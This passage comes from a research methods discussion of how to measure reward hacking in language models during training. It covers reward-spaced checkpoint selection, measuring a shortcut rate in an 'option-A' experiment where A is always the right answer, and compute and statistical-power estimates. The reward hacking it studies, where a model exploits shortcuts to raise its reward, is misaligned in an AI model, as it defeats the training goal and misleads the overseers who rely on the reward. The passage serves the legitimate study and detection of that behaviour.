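- *Held-out test set.* Use one set of unbiased data for the curves and for choosing checkpoints, and a separate set for the final scores.

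Researchers can also space checkpoints according to the training reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) did this to track hacking in language models. It went through the saved checkpoints in order and picked the next one whose reward was higher than that of the last pick by a set amount. This gave between 5 and 11 intermediate checkpoints per run in two of its environments, and a total of 49 across 18 runs in the third. The rule saves effort when nothing is changing, but it can miss a change in shortcut use that leaves the reward flat, and it never picks a checkpoint because the reward has fallen. Adding a few evenly spaced checkpoints would cover both cases.

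A learning curve takes more work to measure when the shortcut isn't visible in the training answers. It was visible in the programming experiments, so Deng and colleagues could calculate a hacking rate at every step from answers the model had already written. In the option-A experiment, "A" is the right answer to every training question, so the training answers don't show whether the model is using the shortcut. Measuring the A rate requires having the model answer shuffled questions.

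Deng and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of the extra computing needed in that more demanding case. Their runs averaged about 59,000 answers and 28 processor hours each. Suppose a study of similar size tests 20 checkpoints per run on 400 unbiased questions, then tests the last and the selected checkpoint on 400 others. That requires 8,800 extra answers per run, about 15% more than training alone. If each extra answer took as much processor time as a training answer, five runs would need about 20 processor hours in addition to the 140 for training. The actual increase should be smaller for answers of similar length, because testing doesn't update the weights.

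A smaller version, with eight checkpoints and 135 questions, would add less than 2% to the number of answers. The standard error of the A rate would be at most about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 26% to 94%. However, this version would locate the onset only to within about an eighth of the run. If researchers have saved more checkpoints than they have tested, they can then test a few of those between the last low score and the first high one. With 16 saved checkpoints in that gap, four or five more tests would locate the rise, provided the A rate does not fall again in between.
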